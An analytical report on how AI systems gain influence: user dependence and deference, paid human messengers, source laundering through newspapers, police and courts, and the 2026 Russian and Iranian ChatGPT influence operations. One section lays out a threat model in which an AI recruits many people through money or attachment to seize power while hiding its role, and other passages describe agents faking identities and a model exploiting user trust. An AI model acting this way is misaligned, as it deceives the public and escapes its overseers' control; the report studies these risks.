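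People who had the warmer versions felt 6.0 points sadder, out of 100, when conversations ended than people who had the colder ones. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which meant acting on the AI's advice or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. The topic had a larger effect on reliance, which was 8.6 points higher among people assigned to talk about personal matters than among those assigned to talk about politics.

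The trial also came close to testing withdrawal. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The warm versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points to 4, so people became more attached to these versions even as they enjoyed them less. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to participants' mental or social health after four weeks.

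Another four-week trial seems harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to chat, so growing attachment may have led to longer chats rather than the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average dependence was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

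A smaller trial suggests that AI companions aren't unusually addictive. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

Surveys cover more people but show less about causes. In 2026 the polling company Gallup and a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who had used it as a companion were lonelier, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both. Infobae's *Un tercio de los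 jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that the samples were not random in 14 of the 16 countries. The people who asked AI for advice also did not necessarily follow it.

A year-long study of more than 2,000 adults suggests that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and that doing so may then make them lonelier (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Following the same people over time helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, but something else, such as a slow divorce, could still increase both over the same months.

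Many people could leave without much trouble. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes. When asked about losing the chance to discuss their personal lives with AI, 36% expected not to miss it, 40% to miss it slightly and 24% to miss it greatly, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. These are guesses about a loss that hadn't happened. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) questioned users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and 108 of the 439 who answered the second time had stopped using chatbots. (Another 743 never answered the second survey, so the true share could be quite different.)

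### How often do users hand over their judgement?

The largest study of deference comes mainly from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

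Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, but that would still be 76,000 cases a day at 100 million daily conversations. The rate of moderate or severe cases of any kind ranged from under 1% in conversations about software development to about 8% in those about relationships and lifestyle.

Some users asked Claude about almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first, and worried about running out of messages. Others sent romantic messages that Claude had written and regretted it immediately. One said, "I should have listened to my own intuition." Signs that users had acted against their own values in this way appeared in 0.018% of the conversations studied, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%.

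These last two rates are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation on its own and people may not come back to tell a chatbot about their regrets. The broader measures could be too high, because they record only a risk of harm. Someone who asks Claude to write a break-up message, for example, may already know what she wants to say. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

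Users who relied more heavily on Claude were more likely to have conversations that put their judgement at risk. Reliance may not be the cause, since a personal crisis could lead someone both to lean on an AI and to want somebody else to decide. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. A company that trained its AI only to win approval might therefore encourage deference without meaning to.

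### When refusing AI means falling behind

Competition can make people dependent on AI even if they don't like it. Suppose accountants charge £100 for a job that takes £80 worth of their time, and AI cuts that cost to £50. The first accountant to use it earns an extra £30 per job. Once most use it, competition might push the price down to £60, and anyone who still refuses loses £20 on every job. She may then start using an AI service despite disliking its terms, or accept advice from it that she doubts because she can't spend time checking it when a job earns only £60.

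Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. They argue that if those teams win by being faster, a growing amount of important work could fail to reflect human values. They can't test this prediction with their data on conversations.

Governments could face similar pressure. A trade negotiator who reads every draft unaided may lose to one whose AI compares them all overnight, and no regulator has authority over both countries to slow them down. The debate about trusted AI advisers included the same worry about politicians who ignore an AI that is usually right. But a ministry that needs AI and can choose among five suppliers is much less exposed to any one of them, unless all five make the same mistakes.

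### What would make it easier to leave?

A better alternative would help the bank's customer more than a cheaper switch would. The table shows the largest burden she would accept if she expected to stay for a year.

| Situation | Value of the alternative per month | Switching cost | Largest burden per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | £20 | £120 | £40 |
| She can transfer her records easily | £20 | £0 | £30 |
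| A close rival appears | £45 | £120 | £15 |
| Both | £45 | £0 | £5 |

Data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, would still be useful. Wu cites research arguing that users without it have less power to negotiate when prices or services change, though its effect on competition depends on the market. A transfer can move a user's records and past conversations but not the model's manner, so it would have done little for the user who missed Rui.

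An open model, which anyone can download, protects her in a different way, because nobody can withdraw a copy that runs on her own computer or change its personality overnight. She would have to pay for the hardware and maintain it herself, and the model might be less capable than the one she left. She could also defer to it just as much as she did to the old one.

Another safeguard is a person who can take over from the AI. Many people already have someone to turn to. In the Elon University survey, 59% of companion users said they would rather talk with friends or family than with AI. Keeping a fallback at work takes more effort, because people forget skills they don't use. A tax office could have its staff assess a sample of returns without AI each month. Such practice costs money, so a business under pressure from rivals has a reason to skip it.

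Sharma and colleagues say some lost skills don't matter, such as navigating by the stars now that people have satellite navigation. They are more concerned about losing the skills people need to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. A customer who can't work out a fund's fee without the bank's adviser has lost one of these skills.

### Who holds the influence?

When people depend on an AI service, the influence usually belongs to the provider. OpenAI decided when to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, who could have it back, and for how long. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A business that builds on another company's model, such as a bank, has influence over the customers who depend on it but itself depends on the model's supplier.

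Users can put pressure on a provider when many of them complain together, as they did in August 2025. OpenAI had more to lose from angry subscribers that month than in February 2026, when, by its own count, few people still used the model.

A model can't normally raise its price, close an account or keep itself in service. But it produces the summaries and advice that users rely on, so a model with its own aim could exploit a user's trust without its provider noticing. The provider could retrain or replace it once somebody found out. To threaten a user with losing the service, the model would need control over who gets access. A company might give that control to an AI that polices its accounts, and could later withdraw it.

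## Do paid human messengers make an AI's claims more credible?

An AI that people distrust could have a person speak for it. Suppose the bank's AI adviser has failed to win over its customer, so the bank pays a woman whose cookery videos the customer has watched for years to recommend the fund. The cook can offer several things that the adviser can't:

- a known identity, so the customer can look up what she has recommended before
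- membership of a group the customer belongs to, such as parents on a tight budget
- apparent independence from the bank
- a reputation that she could lose by recommending a bad fund
- physical presence, if they ever meet

The cook's recommendation is informative mostly because she is independent. Suppose that without payment she would recommend a good fund 60% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, which gives her recommendation a likelihood ratio of 6. If the bank pays her to recommend its fund whatever she thinks of it, the ratio is 1. A customer who doesn't know about the payment will still use 6. One who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden payment should use about 1.5, even if the cook is unpaid, so secret payments also hurt creators who don't take them.

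The cook's reputation works like a bond, but only if she expects people to find out. If exposure would cost her £30,000 in lost business and she thinks the chance of exposure is 10%, her expected loss is £3,000, so she gains by accepting £5,000. If she thought the chance was 50%, she would want more than £15,000.

### Does it matter if people know that an AI wrote the words?

If people discounted messages just because an AI wrote them, a paid human messenger would help even without seeming independent. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest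 were told nothing about the author.

In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, messages about policies raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. Messages labeled as human-written raised it about one point more than those labeled as AI-written, a difference that could easily be chance, and the AI label did no worse than no label. Among participants who believed the label, the gap was 1.8 points, close to statistical significance. Older people's support rose 3.1 points less with the AI label than with the human one. So a human name might add a point or two. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the messages relied on evidence. They suspect an AI label would weaken a personal story more.

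Some studies have found a larger penalty for AI labels. In one study covered by *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. But people's opinion of a message can differ from its effect on them. In another study in the survey, readers considered an adviser less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

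The penalty also depends on the audience and the setting. In *Know Your Author* (2026), labels made almost no difference on average to how people rated short stories, though readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend stories with an AI label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when people thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The same paper notes that when some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. If this holds for advertising labels, a secretly paid post may seem more credible because other creators label theirs.

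Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign-chatbot experiment showed that hiding a message's purpose matters more than hiding its author. Participants who read the chatbot's instructions were less persuaded, thought worse of the campaign, and supported stronger penalties for it. A human messenger is therefore useful to an AI's operator mainly for concealing who wants the audience to believe the claim.

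### How much influence do online creators have?

The largest field experiment on this took place during the 2024 American election campaign. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged most of them to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three kinds of creator:

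- political creators with progressive views, whose videos were 77% political
- mostly apolitical creators, such as food and fashion enthusiasts, who occasionally covered policy from a progressive angle (20% political)
- creators who avoided politics, as a comparison

Some participants could also earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. The main results come from these participants, who watched far more than those who got only a recommendation. Following either kind of progressive creator moved their policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), compared with following non-political creators. It also shifted their donations towards liberal causes by about ten percentage points, but did not make them more likely to vote.

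The mostly apolitical creators posted far fewer political videos than the political ones but changed policy views about as much, and their followers rated them as more trustworthy. Effects were largest among people who felt most connected to their creators. An AI's operator might therefore gain more from paying a popular cook than a political commentator, although the cook can't talk about politics too often. Chmel and colleagues cite a study in which loyal followers of Instagram influencers drifted away when the influencers suddenly became political.

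The experiment doesn't isolate the value of a human voice. Another group got similar arguments by text message and email, which had weaker effects, but those messages took much less time to read than months of videos took to watch. Part of the gap between the groups arose because followers of the non-political creators became more conservative. The researchers also paid viewers for their attention, which few campaigns do. A smaller field experiment with young adults, *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026), lasted a month and found no change in attitudes, according to Chmel and colleagues.

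A nonprofit programme paid the mostly apolitical creators below-market rates to make their policy videos, but it let them choose the issue and speak in their own voice, so the results may not carry over to a creator who reads a script. Managers of the programme helped design the study but had no access to its data.

### What do human voices cost?

Several campaigns in 2026 paid creators to spread political messages, including some about AI. People and organisations funded these campaigns, rather than AIs, but the campaigns show what an AI with a budget would have to pay for advocates and how little the audience might learn about the payment.

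Build American AI, a nonprofit with links to technology investors, first paid lifestyle creators to praise American AI in videos about topics such as family routines. In a second phase, marketing agencies offered creators money to warn about Chinese AI and suggested scripts for them to deliver while cooking or looking after children. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, says some posts were labelled as advertising but didn't always make clear who had paid for them.

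A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, concluded that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share links to articles about AI. Some articles defended chip sales to China, and others attacked AI companies as "woke". The influencers' shortened links passed through a tracking address that the investigation connected to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or other action. Most posts didn't mention payment. The evidence is indirect, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

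Other campaigns hire people hardly anyone has heard of. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, a New York Times report (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026), identified more than 100 creators whom a progressive group had paid to make videos about the cost of living. One of them, "Drew", complained about prices near Dallas in a video that got nearly three million views. He later admitted that he didn't live in Texas and that all of it was paid work. The report also mentions a similar campaign for tighter regulation of AI.

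Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* exposed a network of YouTube channels that is the nearest thing to an AI speaking through people. Digiday's *WTF is a ghost creator?* reports that actors posed as independent commentators and read political scripts apparently written by a language model. About a dozen channels drew more than 45 million views. Mesazhi's *Aktorë me pagesë dhe skenarë nga AI* reports that one actor said he didn't know who was funding the videos because he dealt with a middleman. A company called Virelox had advertised for presenters, but it denied producing material for political campaigns.

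An operator can also use AI-generated presenters instead of people. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that the New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts with such presenters. Nobody has established who runs the accounts, but TikTok thinks they belong to spammers looking for views.

| Messenger | Typical or reported price |
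|---|---|
| AI-generated presenter | $1 to $3 to make a post |
| Actor reading a script | $26 per video in one advertisement |
| Little-known creator | Up to $30 per post |
| Lifestyle creator warning about Chinese AI | Thousands of dollars per video |
| Lifestyle creator with 9.5 million TikTok followers | $25,000 for what appeared to be one political post |
| Political creator with 14 million TikTok followers | $400,000 in total from one campaign |

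The last two prices come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article.

A cheaply hired human presenter costs roughly ten times as much as an AI-generated one, but offers few of the advantages the cook has. Someone who appears under a false name and lies about where they live has no known identity and hardly any reputation to lose. Their main remaining advantage is a real face, which Digiday suggests is less likely to put off viewers who are wary of AI. That advantage may shrink as generated faces improve. AI agents can also invent people. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, some used fake identities to deceive a real person, according to Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*.

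### Why do messengers refuse, leak or change the message?

Messengers with an established reputation have more reason to turn down an offer. The comedian Ryan Kelly, who has 5.6 million TikTok followers, refused $25,000 to say in a video that a businessman accused of money laundering was innocent. Kelly makes videos about scams and found the claims dubious. He then described the offer publicly, and two other creators soon deleted videos that closely resembled the script he had received, Straight Arrow News reports.

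Secrecy can put people off. A Michigan creator asked who was paying for some videos about rising costs and got the name of a political group. The agency's emails said the videos wouldn't carry a paid-partnership label or mention the group. She declined because something didn't feel right, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. If she hadn't asked, she might have made the videos without knowing who was paying.

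Some paid messengers don't know who is funding them. In 2024, two American commentators said they hadn't known that the company paying them got its money from Russia, according to Fortune (2024). An employee of the Russian state broadcaster RT had invented a second fake persona to press creators for more posts. Columbia Journalism Review reports that one commentator still objected to sharing a video because it felt like "overt shilling". So hiding the funder doesn't guarantee that messengers will comply, since they also judge what they are asked to say.

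An operator can control the exact wording by supplying a script, but matching scripts make a campaign easy to spot, as the two deleted videos show. Creators who choose their own words sound more sincere but may say something the operator didn't want. Semafor reported that some of the creators Tom Steyer paid to support his campaign for governor of California got little feedback on what they wrote. Emails they sent to two rival creators became evidence in complaints to the state's political regulator.

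Payment also gives messengers bargaining power. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, said some creators had asked for thousands of dollars and threatened to endorse Trump if they weren't paid. An AI that depended on a famous advocate would face the same kind of demand.

A creator with nearly 800,000 followers told The New York Times that he took money only from candidates he would have supported anyway. If the cook followed that rule, her recommendation would still have a likelihood ratio of 6. But her audience couldn't check whether she followed it, and she might like the bank more after it had paid her. The creator had at first criticized Steyer, whose campaign paid him $21,500, though he said he had come to see Steyer as the most viable candidate.

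### What must a paid messenger disclose?

In the United States, federal law requires creators to disclose payments for advertising products, but the Federal Trade Commission exempts political messages and the Federal Election Commission has never adopted a rule for creators. Four states require disclosure, but only in state and local races. A bill that Representative Mark Takano introduced in June 2026 would cover anyone paid by a candidate or political committee, though Takano acknowledges that campaigns might evade it by paying through several layers of contractors.

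Where disclosure is required, people disagree about who has to provide it. Steyer's campaign said the creators were responsible for disclosing. The man who received $400,000 said he didn't need a disclaimer because the campaign had hired him to consult, not to post, according to the Miami Herald.

Platform rules can make payment disclosures harder to find. TikTok bans paid political posts, and one creator said he had agreed with a campaign to put the disclosure in the comments so that TikTok wouldn't remove the video. In seven cases, The New York Times found disclosures only in a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as potentially offensive.

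The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people in the United States who spread information on behalf of a foreign government, company or person to register with the Department of Justice. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison. In the European Union, political advertisements must name their sponsor. Since August 2026, chatbot providers there have also had to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't help viewers when a person reads out the chatbot's script.

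If an AI agent hired a creator with its owner's money, naming the owner would tell viewers whose interests the message served, unless the agent was pursuing an aim of its own. In that case, the owner's name could mislead viewers, and the owner might not know about the payment.

### Could an AI work through many people at once?

Some people who worry about powerful AI think it wouldn't need to persuade the public itself. Their argument goes roughly like this:

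1. Individual humans have taken control of whole countries, so an AI could in principle do it by helping the right person.
2. Most people who try this fail, and luck matters. But an AI could back many people at once and put more effort into those who make progress.
3. It could recruit them through attachment as well as money. Some people already act on behalf of chatbots they love, or that have convinced them they are historically important.
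4. These people could do what software can't, such as winning over a politician who dislikes computers or discrediting someone who wants to restrict the AI.

Even without political genius, a likeable AI might bring together five capable people who would never otherwise have cooperated, because each of them trusted it.

Critics reply that societies, unlike software, notice strange events and push back. Many ambitious people already compete for power, and they would have AI too. Historical dictators also depended on supporters who limited what they could do. Critics add that the engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI seem less likely than others to get attached to one, though this rests on casual observation. Defenders answer that crises weaken resistance, that AI may cause such crises, and that an AI could wait for one.

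Backing many people also makes exposure more likely. Suppose an AI recruits 100 people, each with an independent 1% chance of gaining real power and a 2% chance of revealing the scheme. There is a 63% chance that at least one gains power and an 87% chance that at least one reveals the scheme. The AI could limit the damage by keeping its recruits apart and hiding its role from them. But shared scripts, links or payments can still connect them, as the Urban Legend investigation shows, and recruits who know nothing about the plan are harder to coordinate.

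Advocates who are attached to an AI have some advantages over paid ones. They mean what they say, they won't leave for a higher bidder, and they have no payment to disclose. For example, the users who campaigned to bring back GPT-4o put pressure on OpenAI without anyone hiring them. But they campaigned openly for something they wanted themselves, and getting people to serve an aim they don't share is harder. An audience that knew an advocate was attached to the AI would also have reason to discount what they said about it, much as if the AI had paid them.

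## How do AI-originated claims gain the backing of trusted institutions?

A newspaper, police force or court can add more credibility to an AI's claim than a popular cook can, and it doesn't need to be paid. It may not even know the claim came from an AI.

Suppose the bank's AI adviser makes up a figure, that the bank's fund beats nine in ten of its rivals, and the customer doesn't believe it. A month later she reads the same figure in a guide by a consumer charity she trusts. It could have got there, and back to her, in five steps:

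1. The adviser produces the claim.
2. The bank's marketing agency places it with an intermediary, such as a freelance writer who sells an article to a small finance website.
3. Other websites repeat the figure without saying where they found it.
4. The charity cites one of those websites in its guide.
5. The adviser tells the customer that, according to the charity, the fund beats nine in ten of its rivals.

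Source laundering means passing a claim through people or institutions so that its audience does not see where it came from. The people who pass it on don't have to lie, because each can honestly assume that someone earlier checked it.

A charity can also publish an AI's false claim by accident. If someone there asks a chatbot about the fund and copies a made-up answer into the guide, the customer reads the same false figure, though nobody meant to deceive her. Careless errors are easier to stop because checking the fund's published results would catch them, whereas a launderer who expects that check can forge the results too.

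### Six reports from one source

Suppose the customer starts with odds of 1 to 99 on a surprising claim and then sees it in six reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If six reporters investigated separately, she can multiply the ratios:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729.

Her odds become 729 to 99, a probability of about 88%. If all six reports repeat one source, she should count the ratio only once, which makes her odds 3 to 99, or about 3%.

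Usually she can't tell which of these happened, and even a small chance of copying makes the reports much weaker evidence. Suppose only six outlets cover the subject, and each would report the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false. If the outlets work separately, all six would report a false claim only once in 15,625 cases. If five of them copy the sixth, that happens one time in five. So when all six report a false claim, copying is almost certainly the reason. If she puts the chance of copying at just 1%, her estimate that the claim is true drops from 88% to about 20%. At 50%, it is back to about 3%.

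Reports can share an origin even if no reporter has read another's work. Six journalists who put the same question to the same chatbot may all get the same wrong answer. The customer therefore has to count origins rather than reports, and two separate origins would take her only to about 8%.

### The Russian and Iranian operations of 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that belonged to two laundering operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one Dark Clark and the Iranian one Bogus Bylines.

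The Russian operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place. After the Polish press picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed refusing entry to Bandera's supporters. A journalist who checked the story would have found a real school and a real event, even though the operatives had lied about who asked for it.

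The operatives also ran a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. Lautman reports that they used the invented name Mia Clark to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work (*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The centre published more than 60 articles. Antoniuk (2026) reports that much of this was original research, and that the staff seem to have had no idea they worked for Russians (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Unlike paid influencers, who know that somebody is paying for a message, these researchers thought they were just doing research.

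Other parts of the campaign were forged. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group spread a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off La Paz's water. The government had to deny it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI counted about a dozen outlets that published them, while Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026), a translated Washington Post article, reports at least 20. One of the invented journalists, Ervin Hoskins, got a column into the Port St. Joe Star, a small Florida weekly, through PeaceVoice, a think tank in Oregon. The paper's editor told the Post that PeaceVoice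 had been sending him columns for years, so he saw no need to check this one's origin or author. PeaceVoice's director had thought the column was authentic.

Much of this would have been possible before chatbots existed:

| Part of the operation | What AI contributed | What people did by ordinary deception |
|---|---|---|
| Russian research centre | Internal reports and some public material | Hid behind a false name and hired real researchers |
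| School events in Peru | Reports to superiors about the results | Impersonated an education authority |
| Forged leaks | Fake documents and scripts for recordings | Passed them off as genuine |
| Iranian articles | Polished drafts, fitted them to each outlet's rules and wrote the pitches | Posed as Western journalists |
| Iranian comments | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Posted them from the operation's own accounts |

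People funded both operations and set their aims. OpenAI could take away the operators' access to ChatGPT, but not their staff, their other accounts or the articles they had already placed.

OpenAI rated each campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. It gave the Russian operation a 5, the first it had given, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts, while one outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. The same operators, using the same chatbot, had much greater reach when they published under an outlet's name. This fits OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo's remark two years earlier that AI can produce content but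 doesn't solve the problem of getting it to people in a way that seems credible (Michigan Public, 2024).

However, the ratings are weak evidence of persuasion. A campaign rates higher on the scale if it gets from social media into the press, so a placed article scores well even if hardly anyone reads it. Follower counts don't measure readership either. The Florida column prompted one letter to the editor, which the editor considered unusual for a piece on a national subject.

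The operators' own claims are even less reliable, and their superiors were being misled too. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that the Russians asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and that the Iranians used a deceptive calculation to measure their impact on social media.

### How a police force and a court adopted invented facts

The British police decision raised in the debate about trusted AI advisers is a case of carelessness. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police prepared a risk report for a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli team Maccabi Tel Aviv. The local Safety Advisory Group, which brings together public bodies under the city council, received the report and advised against admitting Maccabi's fans. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took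 place. A member of the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*.

A police officer who says "Copilot mentions a match against West Ham" gives people a reason to look it up. Once the match appeared in a police report, the group had less reason to doubt it, because people expect the police to know about past trouble at football.

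The invented match probably didn't decide the matter. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026) reports that the police inspectorate blamed confirmation bias, because the force had stopped being open-minded and read new information as support for what it already believed. The force had also overstated the threat from Maccabi's fans in other ways. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee later found more inaccurate evidence from Copilot. People are less likely to check an error that supports what they already believe, whether it comes from an AI or a colleague.

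Courts have also adopted invented facts. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a divorce case in which the trial judge had signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two court decisions that did not exist. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer's reply added 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court suspected the use of generative AI, cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

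The judge's signature made a lawyer's false citations part of a court's reasoning, which other lawyers could then have cited. The wife caught them because losing the case gave her a strong reason to look them up. In Birmingham, the Maccabi fans had the most to gain from checking, but they had no seat on the advisory group.

### How much published text comes from AI?

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. At three leading national papers, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles, and only five disclosed the use of AI. Any detector makes mistakes, and some of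 the researchers work for Pangram's maker, which gains from showing that its product is useful.

Similarly, Kobak and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models had helped to write at least 13.5% of biomedical journal abstracts in 2024. They based the estimate on words, such as "delves", that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release.

None of this shows that the articles are false. A doctor may use a chatbot to tidy up the English in an accurate paper, and a human can write a false paper without AI. Using AI matters more when it replaces checks that readers assume somebody made, such as a named reporter phoning people or a named scientist reading the works in the footnotes.

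The news site The Wire by Acutus went further and automated much of the reporting. Its software drafted and reviewed stories and sent out bots that used false names to ask real people for quotes, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. A detector classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-generated. The scheme came to light after "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at an advocacy group, for comment on an AI bill. Web searches found no such reporter at the site, according to Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. A real quote from someone like Calvin would have made the article look like ordinary journalism. The site still had human owners who could have switched the software off.

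### What makes an endorsement informative?

An institution's approval is evidence for a claim only if the institution is more likely to approve the claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose the customer thinks the bank's claim has a 20% chance of being true, and two charities review such claims.

| | Rubber stamp | Real review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true claims approved | 95% | 80% |
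| Share of false claims approved | 95% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | 1 | 8 |
| Her estimate after approval | 20% | 67% |

The stricter charity also turns away more true claims, so even an honest bank might prefer the one that rubber-stamps them. But rejecting more claims does not by itself make a charity's approval stronger evidence, because a charity that rejected half of all claims by tossing a coin would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.

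A reviewer has to check claims independently to separate true ones from false ones. The charity may find the adviser's error if it calculates the fund's returns from published prices, but if it asks the bank to confirm the figure, it will get the same claim again. A reviewer also needs access to the original sources. A member of the safety group who asked for the source of the West Ham match would have found that there wasn't one.

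Reviewers who have access to the evidence may still not check it. The Georgia judge could have looked up both decisions in a few minutes. Liability gives reviewers a reason to check, provided that it falls on the person who can do so. The appeals court fined the lawyer but not the judge. The Birmingham affair forced out the chief constable, which may make other police forces more careful.

Finally, a reviewer must be able to reject claims. A charity that earns a fee for each approval loses money when it rejects one, and a small newspaper that needs to fill its pages also has a reason to accept what it is sent. PeaceVoice's director now plans to require a video call before accepting anything else from Hoskins. The call would test whether the author exists, though generated video may make the test less reliable.

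Even good reviewers give weak protection if a sender can try many of them. Suppose 20 outlets each apply the strict charity's standards and judge articles independently. A false article sent to all of them has an 88% chance of getting into at least one, and a true one is almost certain to. If a reader knows only that some outlet published the article, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1 rather than 8. The Iranian operators had ChatGPT rewrite drafts to suit particular outlets and write the emails to their editors, so it takes much less work to keep trying. Editors could reduce the problem by sharing a list of rejected articles, but this might also spread one editor's mistake.

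Some institutions never endorsed what appeared under their experts' names. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to promote. Its website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. An email to any of them would have revealed that the listing was false.

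### Do provenance records, labels and corrections help?

Some image generators embed a provenance record in their pictures, which shows where the file came from and how it has changed. OpenAI also has a tool that checks whether its models made an image. Infobae reports that this tool identified the portrait beside Hoskins's Florida column as AI-generated. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*, Instagram's public information placed his account in Iran, although he claimed to be American. An editor who made either check might have asked more questions. Neither check is conclusive, because a real writer may use an AI portrait and an operator can disguise a location.

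Provenance is harder to preserve for text, because anyone can retype a paragraph and the copy carries no record of the original. Even a perfect record would have correctly shown that human researchers in Latin America wrote many of the Russian centre's articles. That would have reassured readers without telling them who was paying the researchers, which they needed to know.

Labels that disclose AI use have the same weakness. If the Florida column had carried one, readers would still have thought that an American freelancer was responsible for it. Knowing that the operators were in Iran would have helped them more. Readers could then have stopped counting the column as the opinion of one more independent American, though this wouldn't have refuted its argument about the cost of the war, which PeaceVoice's director still considered legitimate criticism.

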